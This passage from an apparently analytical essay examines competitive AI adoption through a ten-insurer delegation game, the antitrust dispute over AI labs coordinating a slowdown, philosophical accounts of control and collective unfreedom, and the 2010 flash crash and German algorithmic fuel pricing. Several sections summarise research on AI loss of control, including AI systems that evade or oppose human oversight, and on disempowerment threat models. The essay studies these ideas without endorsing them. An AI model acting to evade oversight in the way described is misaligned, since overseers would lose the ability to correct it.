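On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They seek an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. When Levine (2026) updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* on 3 October, the case was still at the complaint stage and the court had not certified a class, so the allegations were untested.

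If the subscribers' theory succeeds, doing what Collins recommends will be risky for a firm. An insurer that announces "we will keep human sign-off if four others do" takes a step towards forming a group, but a court could also read the announcement as an offer to restrain trade.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and object only to replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They don't object to companies asking Congress or an agency for regulation, or even for an exemption. This makes their position more reasonable, since individual restraint is little use to the tenth insurer.

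#### Exemption, guidance or regulation

Officials have been suspicious of the companies' motives. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. An exemption did have some support in Congress, however. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to pass one.

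The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could protect their lead even if the danger they cited were imaginary. The scope of the exemption also matters. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies seeking a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The ten insurers could likewise use meetings about sign-off to fix their prices. They would be easier to trust if they published the agreement, opened it to every insurer and let an outsider attend the meetings.

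The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought government guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition, given the engineers' case. A third preferred regulation in advance, saying that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

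Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers have done. Guidance would therefore reduce the legal risk of cooperating but not eliminate it, and it wouldn't force a reluctant rival to join.

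In November, Amodei published a second essay, which proposed principles for legislation. They include outside testing and a speed limit on AI development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that asks for a law binding itself and its rivals gives better evidence of sincerity than one that asks for permission to make a private agreement. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a large company may welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

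#### What firms can still do

A duty to organise can't simply require an insurer to sign an illegal pact, but it can still require the insurer to try legal routes. US courts have long held that competitors may jointly petition the government for a law, even one that would limit competition between them, provided the petition isn't a sham. The ten insurers could ask together for a rule requiring human sign-off. They could also submit a draft pact to the Justice Department, or work through a standards body, which one of the Chamber's experts thought might deal with safety concerns under existing law. An insurer that has tried these routes and failed can fairly say that the law prevented it from organising.

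Governments have less excuse than companies for failing to agree on limits, because antitrust law doesn't stop states from making treaties. The states that lead in AI may lawfully agree to limits that would be risky for their companies to negotiate. They would still have to find a way to detect and penalise breaches.

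## Whether an outcome without an author is out of human control

If the ten insurers never organise, they will end at −3 without anyone having decided that they should. Writers on AI policy, moral responsibility and organisations mean different things by "control", and the insurers have control over this outcome in some of these senses but not in others.

### Constraining a machine, guiding an action, reaching a goal

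In AI policy, control usually means the ability to constrain an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system to have capabilities that can undermine control, a tendency to use them, and an environment that lets it do so. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which widespread adoption makes people rely too heavily on AI.

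Competitive adoption falls under what Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call passive loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. People hand important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss, the AI systems themselves get around human oversight or oppose it. Uuk and colleagues study only active loss, which they judge "weakly plausible" on evidence from systems available up to mid-2025, so their judgement doesn't apply to the insurers.

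If control means constraining AI systems, the insurers have not lost it. Every agent settles claims as its owner told it to, and any insurer can switch its agent off. Some definitions of loss of control in the same field are broader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, says that loss of control can also build up through drift and dependency, without any single event.

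In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as they have "guidance control" over it. People have guidance control when the action comes from their own way of making decisions, and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Suppose a learner turns right in a car with dual controls, and the instructor would have forced the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner still guided the car to the right, even though she could not have made it go left.

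When an insurer's nine rivals have delegated, it still has guidance control over its own decision to join them. Its board weighs the reasons and would have decided differently if, for example, the regulator had threatened a large enough fine. That helps to justify blaming the insurer for its part in the harm. But guidance control belongs to whoever makes a decision, and the ten insurers make no decision together, so nobody has guidance control over what the industry does as a whole.

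Chin and colleagues start from what people want to achieve rather than from machines or actions. Their definition, setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, even though anyone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what they want. The paper gives four conditions for being in control:

1. Whoever is in control can set attainable goals, and can change them when circumstances change.
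2. There is a working control loop, which means repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
3. There is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby called this "requisite variety".
4. The goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole.

Chin and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an office that has to stay within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat has to measure the temperature often enough, and the heating has to be powerful enough for a blizzard.

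Suppose the ten insurers' goal is to stay at 0. They can sense what is happening, because each can read the table, and they have the capacity to prevent the harm, because any five can do so by refusing to delegate. But they have no way to adopt the goal together and decide who will do what, and each firm's own goal of keeping its customers works against the common one. This diagnosis is more useful than saying the industry is out of control, because it identifies what a remedy has to supply. Better information would help these firms little, but a procedure for making a joint decision and a penalty for breaking it would help a lot.

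Control in this sense also depends on who is supposed to have it and over what. A delivery company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. An insurer can control its agents and its costs but not what happens to its industry.

Humanity is the hardest case. Chin and colleagues describe it as having "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, through culture, markets and competition between ideas. The lack of a central authority makes control difficult but evidently not impossible, because humanity sometimes behaves as if it had a control loop. For example, scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering.

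This account of humanity has a weakness. Chin and colleagues allow us to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as when we say that mathematicians as a group aim to discover truths. By the same reasoning, the insurers aimed to delegate and succeeded, so they would have been in control all along. To avoid this conclusion, we need evidence of what a group wants that doesn't come from what it ends up doing. The scores provide that evidence in the example, but we have nothing comparable for humanity.

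### An argument that control has been lost

With the definition by Chin and colleagues, we can state the case for a loss of control without mentioning rogue machines:

1. Control over an outcome needs someone, a person or a group, who can set a goal for it and reach that goal.
2. Under competitive adoption, nobody can do this.
3. People once could.
4. So people have lost control.

The conclusion follows if "people" and "outcome" keep the same meaning throughout the argument. But each premise is open to doubt, and the doubts have different consequences.

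### Control without a controller

Nobody decides how much bread a city will eat next week. If people want more, bakers sell out, order more flour and bake more loaves. The amount follows what people want, although no person or group set a goal for it. Perhaps that is all the control we need, in which case premise 1 is false.

We can test this idea on the ten firms by changing how much they mind the shared harm and seeing whether the result changes. Suppose each firm loses *h* from the harm instead of 3. A firm still gains 4 by delegating, except when exactly five rivals delegate, when it gains 4 − *h*. If *h* is below 4, delegating is better whatever the others do, so all ten delegate. Raising *h* from 1.5 to 3 would therefore not change what the firms do.

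If *h* is above 4, a firm that sees exactly five others delegating would rather refuse. Delegation therefore stops at five when the firms choose in turn, and the harm never occurs. But suppose all ten delegate before they discover how bad the harm is. Even if *h* is 100, a firm that goes back alone loses 4 and still suffers the harm, so no firm goes back. If only six had delegated, any one of them would have gained by going back, because that would have ended the harm. Once a seventh has delegated, no firm can end the harm alone, so it continues even if every firm wants it to end.

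The worry therefore remains even if we give up premise 1. If control means that outcomes respond to what people want, the insurers may have had control and then lost it at a point we can identify. Gradual disempowerment is a similar fear that economies and governments will stop responding to people.

It also matters whose wants an outcome responds to. The insurance market responds quickly to customers who want their claims paid within minutes, but hardly at all to members of the public who would suffer in a breakdown. And an outcome can respond to people's wants without being under their control. *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, a philosophy paper that draws on Pettit's theory of freedom, gives the example of a slave whose master is "very nice" and lets the slave do many things. The slave gets what they want, but only as long as the master agrees. Responsiveness seems a good substitute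 for control only if it would continue even if those with the power to end it changed their minds.

### Unused power

Premise 2 is false for any industry subject to a working legislature. A legislature could pass a law next month requiring human sign-off at all ten insurers. If it doesn't, it still has the power to, just as people who stay home on election day still have the right to vote.

The power of the insurers themselves is less clear. Any five of them could prevent the harm if all five chose to, but they have no procedure for making that choice together. Five strangers who each know one digit of the code to a safe can, in a sense, open it, but we wouldn't say that they control what is inside. The insurers are better placed, since they know one another and could set up a procedure. A legislature already has a procedure for making decisions, and police and courts to enforce them.

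*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) relies on a similar distinction. It defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's path and any realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't amount to this, because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

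Legal power may not be enough for effective control. A legislature that never learns how many insurers have dropped sign-off has the power to act but no reason to use it. If its officials rely on the same agents to tell them how the industry is doing, it may not learn until the breakdown. The opacity that Uuk and colleagues mention matters because it can remove the sensing part of the control loop while leaving every legal power in place.

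*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical to how people should respond. For the ten insurers, a common rule is neither, because it would raise every firm from −3 to 0. If delegating saved each firm more than 3, the rule would leave them all worse off, and they would probably lobby against it. That would make the rule harder to pass, but we should hesitate to call a legislature unable to act just because an industry would object. The distinction matters because a legislature that was unwilling to act owes the public an explanation, unlike one that couldn't have acted.

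Premise 2 is most plausible for rival states, which have no legislature above them. They can still make treaties, as they did over CFCs. But the CFC treaty had advantages that a treaty on military AI would lack. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and no country expected that giving up CFCs would put it at a military disadvantage.

### Whether people ever had control

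Some writers argue that people never had the control they are said to be losing. Chin and colleagues attribute this objection to a 2021 work by Lee. The objection has some historical support, since nobody chose the spread of farming and nobody steers the world wheat market. Assadi points out that Stone Age people could not have made such a choice, because their technology made worldwide coordination impossible.

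Watson and Brezovec go further, arguing that nobody can command a social system from outside and that the most anyone can do is "perturb" it. If so, governments have never controlled economies. Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is largely about framing. Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. Chin and colleagues seem right, because we need a word for the difference between a central bank that usually meets its inflation target and one that never does, even though neither can order shops to keep their prices down.

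The objection is stronger when applied to the insurers. Before any of them delegated, all ten were at 0, but nobody had set that as a goal for the industry and achieved it. Insurers kept human sign-off because no machine could settle claims. The outcome was inevitable, so by Chin and colleagues' definition nobody controlled it. Premise 3 is therefore false of the industry as a whole. AI agents created something to control, because a regulator could now decide for the first time how many people should check claims.

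Before delegation, a claims handler who saw something odd could stop a payment. Nobody does that job now, so people have lost control over individual claims. They have also failed to gain control over the industry. When people say that competition is taking control away from humanity, they may be combining the two.

A process that nobody has ever controlled can still ruin people. But if nobody ever had control, the task is to build it for the first time rather than to get it back. Assadi is cautiously open to that possibility. For most of history, the technology for a world government that could solve global coordination problems did not exist, so people's failure to choose their past is limited evidence about whether they can choose their future. He suggests that advanced AI could help, since it might enforce rules and preserve a society's values for longer than mortal officials can. AI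 could therefore make control more achievable as well as more necessary, although a society would have to agree on the rules before handing over their enforcement.

### "Everyone agreed to each step"

Someone might accept that nobody controlled the outcome and still deny that anything went wrong. Every insurer chose to delegate, every customer who switched did so willingly, and no AI agent forced anybody. Since each step was voluntary, they could argue, there is no reason to object to the outcome.

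In 1983, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described ten people in a room with one locked door and one heavy key. Whoever picks up the key can open the door and leave, but only one person can get through before the door locks for good. Suppose nobody takes the key. Each person is free to leave, because nobody would stop them, but only as long as none of the others goes first. Cohen concluded that although each is individually free, they are collectively unfree, because they can't all leave.

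Cohen argued that even if any worker under capitalism could save up and start a business, the workers as a class could not all do so. Ehring (1989), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, describes how Cohen used the distinction to support both sides of an old dispute about whether workers are forced to sell their labour. On this view, they need not be forced as individuals, but they are forced as a class.

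Like the ten prisoners, each of the ten insurers is free to try for an outcome that they can't all reach. A firm that delegates alone ends at 4, but only because its gain comes from the others. The first insurer to delegate accepted 4 in place of 0, and the tenth accepted −3 in place of −7. No insurer accepted −3 in place of 0, which is the only choice that would count as agreeing to the overall result. Consent to each step therefore doesn't amount to consent to the result, even if every step was free, informed and sensible.

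The customers' consent is an even weaker defence. They agreed to faster payments, but nobody asked them about the risk of a breakdown. Members of the public who had not bought a policy but would still be hurt did not consent at all.

In another way the insurers are the reverse of the prisoners, who can each leave alone but can't leave together. All ten insurers can stay at 0 together, though none can stay there alone once its rivals delegate. This makes their position more hopeful, because no gaoler has made the better outcome impossible, but it also makes it harder for them to treat what happened as fate.

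#### Is the group unfree, or each member?

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* accepts that something is wrong in Cohen's room but denies that we need collective unfreedom to explain it. One of its reasons is that people belong to a huge number of groups, such as everyone who shares their surname, and it is hard to say which groups' unfreedom should count. The paper prefers Pettit's view that people are less free when others have unchecked power over them, even if nobody uses it. Each prisoner is at the mercy of the other nine, any of whom could walk out and shut him in for ever.

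On this view, what matters is how far people can check the power that others have over them. The paper illustrates three kinds of check with the example of a friend who might visit your home. You can keep her out (preventive control), make her leave if she stays too long (abortive control), or rely on the police and courts to deal with her afterwards if she enters while you are on holiday (responsive control). A regulator could give the public all three kinds of control over insurers by requiring a licence before a firm drops sign-off, suspending the licence when problems appear, and fining firms whose agents cause harm.

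The paper notes that a prisoner has one way to stop the others from shutting him in, which is to leave first and shut them in. It doesn't count this as proper control, because he can protect himself only by doing to them what he fears they will do to him. An insurer that delegates early to avoid losing customers does much the same.

The comparison has limits, because taking a rival's customers is ordinary competition, as between two bakeries on the same street, and not domination. The insurers' power over the public is a better example. The six firms can cause a breakdown that injures people who have no say in what the firms do, and those people are exposed to that power even in years when no breakdown happens.

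### Blame without control, and control without blame

Whether anyone is to blame for an outcome is a separate question from whether anyone could steer it, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Some person or group could steer the outcome | Nobody could steer the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one individual is blameworthy** | A regulator knows that delegation is dangerous, has the power to ban it and does nothing | Anglers who don't know one another each take more than the legal limit, and together they empty a lake |
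| **No individual is blameworthy** | A committee votes by secret majority to reject a proposal | Farming spreads across the world |

The committee has as much control as a group can have. It considers the proposal, makes a decision and gets the result it decided on. Yet no member could have guaranteed a different result, so no member is responsible under the prevention test. Someone who asks instead whether members could have avoided their own part would blame those who voted for a bad decision, if they could be identified. On that view, the case belongs in this cell only if every member voted reasonably on the evidence available.

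The anglers are the opposite. Each of them knows the limit and breaks it, which is wrong whatever anyone else does. But none of them can set the total catch alone, and they can't set it together because they don't know the group exists, so if the lake has no warden, nobody controls how many fish are left.

Whether anyone is to blame for a harm and whether anyone could have prevented it are separate questions. An investigator who finds no culprit should still ask whether any institution had the power to act. A firm that shows it could not have changed the result still has to answer for its own conduct.

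The insurers can end at −3 in more than one cell. If a regulator could have stopped them, they belong in the top left, whatever we think of the firms. With no such regulator and no means of acting together, they resemble the anglers if each could have afforded to refuse, but belong with the early farmers if refusing would have bankrupted them all. An outcome without a single author may therefore be out of human control, but not because it lacks one.

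### The power to go back

If nobody ever controlled the industry as a whole, the fear of losing control may be a fear of losing the chance to change course. Many of the policy definitions include this idea. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which *Signals in the Noise* quotes, includes being unable to return an AI system to "a previous safe state". Uuk and colleagues summarise a proposal by Stix and others to grade loss of control by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. The proposal calls loss of control "bounded" if its consequences are severe but easy to interrupt, and "strict" if they are severe and persistent.

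On this proposal, people lose control to the extent that their power to reverse an outcome shrinks. The ten-firm example shows how this could happen even if the number of firms that have delegated stays the same. At first the harm needs six delegating firms, so any five can prevent it by refusing. Now suppose that insurers lend one another experienced claims handlers in emergencies, and that these handlers retire and are not replaced. The industry can then cope with fewer unchecked agents, so it takes fewer delegating firms to cause the harm. If two are enough, nine firms have to refuse to prevent it.

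| Delegating firms needed to cause the harm | Firms that must refuse to prevent it | Number of groups of that size | Chance that enough firms refuse, if each has a 50% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 252 | 62% |
| 4 | 7 | 120 | 17% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1% |

The last column assumes that the firms decide independently, which real rivals don't, but it shows how quickly the power to prevent the harm can decline. No single firm's position changes, because none could prevent the harm alone at any stage.

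Delegation may also be impossible to undo. If three insurers can never bring back human sign-off, five of the other seven have to refuse, and 21 groups of five could do so. If five insurers can never bring it back, all of the remaining five have to refuse. Once six can never bring it back, no coalition is large enough, and a law requiring sign-off would be useless because at least six firms could not obey it.

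More often, going back will be possible but expensive. Suppose all ten firms have delegated and it costs each firm *c* to rehire and retrain its staff. If five go back together, each one's payoff rises from −3 to about −2.2, so going back is worthwhile only if *c* is below about 0.8. If all ten go back, each one's payoff rises to 0, so going back is worthwhile if *c* is below 3. As staff become harder to replace, *c* rises, and a voluntary pact between five firms stops being worthwhile long before a rule for all ten does. Above 3, the firms would rather keep delegating, and only someone who counted the harm to the public would have a reason to make them go back.

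#### Evidence that going back gets harder

Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI system that, according to Klarna, did the work of 700 people. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. This shows that a firm can reverse a large delegation within a few years. But Klarna had a reason to reverse it, because its own customers were getting worse service. An insurer whose AI agents work well for its customers has no such reason, even if the industry as a whole is close to a breakdown.

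People may also lose the skills they would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In trials by Liu and colleagues, which Chin and colleagues report, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant. After the researchers withdrew it without warning, they solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. These studies measured effects on individuals over hours or months, and an insurer could probably retrain its handlers if it still employed them. They are weaker evidence about a whole industry after ten years, when the people who knew how to do the work may have left.

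#### Why reversibility isn't the same as control

People often control things that they can't reverse. A demolition crew that brings down a tower as planned fully controls the result, although nobody can put the tower back. The governments that eradicated smallpox meant to make the change permanent.

Giving up the power to reverse a decision can be a way of gaining control. The deposit behind the five-firm pact makes it more expensive for a firm to change its mind, which helps the firms reach a goal that none could reach alone. Treating every loss of reversibility as a loss of control would therefore misclassify signing the pact.

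An outcome can also be out of control even if it is easy to reverse. A city's traffic jam clears every evening, but nobody decides how bad it will be the next morning. With a threshold of six, 252 groups of insurers could prevent the harm, but it may still happen because none of them forms. The number of groups is therefore weak evidence that anyone is in a position to prevent it. A legislature that can bind all ten firms has the same power whether the threshold is six or two, so the table greatly exaggerates the loss of control where such a legislature exists.

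Reversibility is therefore a poor definition of control, but its loss is a good warning sign. Reversibility matters most where nobody has control yet, because people can only establish control later if they can still change things. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that failures are inevitable in any system, so what matters is whether they die down or grow. They recommend that organisations give AI systems more responsibility in small steps that can be undone, and keep a fallback for any ability they would otherwise lose.

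A regulator could apply this to insurers by asking each one every year how long it would take to restore human sign-off for all claims, and by requiring a few to prove their answer in a drill. If the answer rose from a month to two years, insurers would be losing their ability to return to human sign-off, even if every agent worked perfectly and no additional firms had delegated.

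## Two cases from markets that use algorithms

Traders and petrol stations delegated decisions to software years before any insurer could delegate claims to an AI agent, so their markets offer some evidence about what happens after many rivals have delegated. In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an outcome hardly anyone had wanted. In Germany, petrol stations earned higher margins once they and their local rivals had both adopted pricing software. No station could have brought this about alone, but probably none of them minded.

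### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A small group of high-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did a large share of the trading. That September the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account of the afternoon. The report did not name the large seller, which was the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

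| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | In an already nervous market, Waddell & Reed starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in its shares |
| From 2:32 | High-frequency firms and other buyers absorb the selling at first. Some buy E-minis and sell shares, which carries the pressure into the stock market |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
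| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Investors make over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it was before the drop |

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016) recounts that Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, while Apple's briefly traded at nearly $100,000.

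Waddell & Reed's program was designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall explain how the program's own sales led it to sell faster. Firms that bought from the program sold contracts on to reduce their own risk, and the next buyers did the same, which raised the trading volume that set the program's pace. If volume rises from 5,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, a program with a 9% target raises its sales from 450 to 3,600.

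Many firms also had similar safety checks, which stopped their programs from trading when something looked wrong. Each check was sensible, but together they took buyers out of the market when it most needed them. The ten insurers could cause the same problem if they all switched off their agents on the same morning, which would leave nobody to settle claims.

### Was the large order to blame?

The official report treats the order as the trigger. The exchange disagreed, saying in a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010) that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the order was a legitimate hedge, entered in the normal way. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but Clearfield and Weatherall also note that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. That history is good evidence that the order could not have caused a crash in a calm market,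 but it doesn't show that the crash would have happened without the order.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms quickly took the last contracts available at a given price, just before the price moved, which left slower traders with a worse one. That raises the cost of being a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell all day, so market makers hold fewer contracts and can absorb less in an emergency. Their later summary for LSE Business Review adds that the intermediaries did not take on large, risky holdings relative to the selling that day. But the E-mini had no designated intermediaries, so none of them breached an assigned duty by holding back.

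A third paper, *The Flash Crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers what it calls suggestive evidence for another explanation. Traders normally keep prices in different markets in line by buying where the price is lower and selling where it is higher. If they stop, a large seller in one market has to rely on the buyers already there. This explanation doesn't exclude the others, since a shortage of buyers would have made the large order more damaging.

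### What Navinder Sarao was guilty of

Five years after the crash, police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. He had been spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for over four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders made up 20–29% of all visible E-mini sell orders. He admitted that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

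The court ordered him to pay a $25.7 million penalty, hand over $12.9 million in gains and never trade in those markets again. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the original 22 charges carried up to 380 years in prison. The judge gave him a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors catch others. He had already spent four months in a London jail.

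He probably did not cause the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 New York time, and Aldrich and colleagues date the steep part of the fall from about 2:41. They studied the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They conclude that the crash would probably have happened without him, and that even if it wouldn't have, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. But they acknowledge that other firms' programs may have been reacting to his orders, a possibility they can't rule out.

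Sarao therefore probably fails the but-for test. He might pass the NESS test, which requires only that his orders were a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the crash. But so might many others, since FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that about 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m. His admission doesn't settle the question either, because although he knew what orders he had placed, he couldn't have known what the market would have done without them.

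FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* separates whether Sarao's trading was illegal from whether it contributed meaningfully to the crash. His conviction settled the first question. He manipulated the market on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, and would have been guilty even if the crash had never happened. On the second question, the case mostly gave the public someone to blame. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had been closer to the truth when he wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

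The prosecution still had some value. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing, including some from high-frequency firms. But catching every spoofer would not stop lawful trading programs from triggering one another.

### Who was responsible for the state of the market?

Clearfield and Weatherall think the search for a cause is a mistake. They compare the market to a sand pile that grows one grain at a time until a grain no different from the rest starts an avalanche. On this view, the state of the market mattered more than the trigger.

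The comparison helps explain the causes but can mislead about responsibility, because people design markets and can change them. The exchange already had a way to pause trading in the E-mini. Individual shares had no equivalent, and the fall was not broad enough to trigger the existing market-wide halt. Thompson would ask whose job it was to notice this gap. The regulators could plead that they had not foreseen such an event, but they could not use that excuse if it happened again.

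They acted fairly quickly. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the changes:

- From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved too sharply.
- In 2012 the SEC approved "limit up-limit down", which replaced those pauses from 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes, and trading pauses if the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds.
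- Under revised rules for the whole market, a one-day fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the day. The first halt had previously required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

Exchanges used the market-wide halts four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). That shows the halts work as designed, though the markets were reacting to a pandemic rather than to their own trading programs. The rules also cover only some markets. In October 2014 prices of US government bonds jumped and fell back in a similar way.

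The flash crash is a clear example of the problem of many hands in van de Poel's sense. Hundreds of firms contributed, most of them lawfully, and probably no individual deserves blame for anything close to the whole crash. The crash fits Matthias's gap less well, because Waddell & Reed's program learned nothing and followed a simple rule. Nobody predicted how it would interact with other firms' programs. A gap in knowledge can therefore open without learning machines, but it also closes faster than Matthias expected, because firms have now been warned about the risk of selling by volume alone.

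People lost control of prices for a few minutes and regained it through a five-second pause. The pause worked because someone had chosen the rule in advance and every E-mini order passed through one exchange. It also did almost no harm, because traders could safely wait five seconds to sell a futures contract. If people across an economy had delegated claims, hiring and deliveries to AI, there would be no single place to install a pause, and stopping everything might hurt people more than the fault did.

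In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders that use up other people's orders to slower traders who care what shares are worth. Each firm that switches to this kind of high-frequency trading makes the market a little more fragile. The ten insurers approach their threshold in much the same way.

### German petrol stations

Unlike a crash, the effects of pricing software in Germany took years and careful statistics to detect. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations there after such software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of which stations used the software. So they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of these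 changes came around the time the software spread.

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a manager might buy it just when local business is improving, and margins would then rise anyway. The researchers therefore used decisions made at each brand's headquarters. If a chain adopts the software across the country, its station in a particular town becomes more likely to use it, for reasons that have little to do with that town.

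In an early version of the study, from 2020, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9% on average for stations with local competitors, but had no such effect for stations without any. Where exactly two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. The published version shows the same pattern. The margin is a small part of the price, most of which is tax and the cost of fuel, so drivers probably paid at most a few cents more per litre.

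The stations without competitors are the most informative part of the study, because they should have gained too if the software had merely helped stations to forecast demand. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which two of the researchers wrote for competition lawyers, concludes that the software may have softened competition. The caution is reasonable, since the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not inspect the software.

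Pricing software that responds quickly could raise margins without any contact between the stations. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, it earns €16 an hour until the other matches the cut, and then both earn €8. Compared with not cutting, it gains €6 an hour before the match and loses €2 an hour afterwards. If the rival takes a day to respond, three more days of low prices cancel the gain. If the rival's software responds within five minutes, the gain is gone 15 minutes later, so there is little point in cutting the price. When only one station has the software, it can still undercut its slower rival, which fits the finding that margins rose only when both adopted it.

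This case differs from the ten-firm example in who loses. The insurers all end up worse off, whereas the stations gain at their customers' expense, like insurers that save more than 3 by delegating. The higher margins are therefore not fully unchosen. Neither station selected them, but both would have wanted to accept them if offered, and the law would have stopped them.

This is also not much of a problem of many hands, because margins rose only when both stations adopted, which makes each a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. But neither station did anything wrong. Each bought a legal product and let it respond to a rival's prices.

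### Language models that set prices

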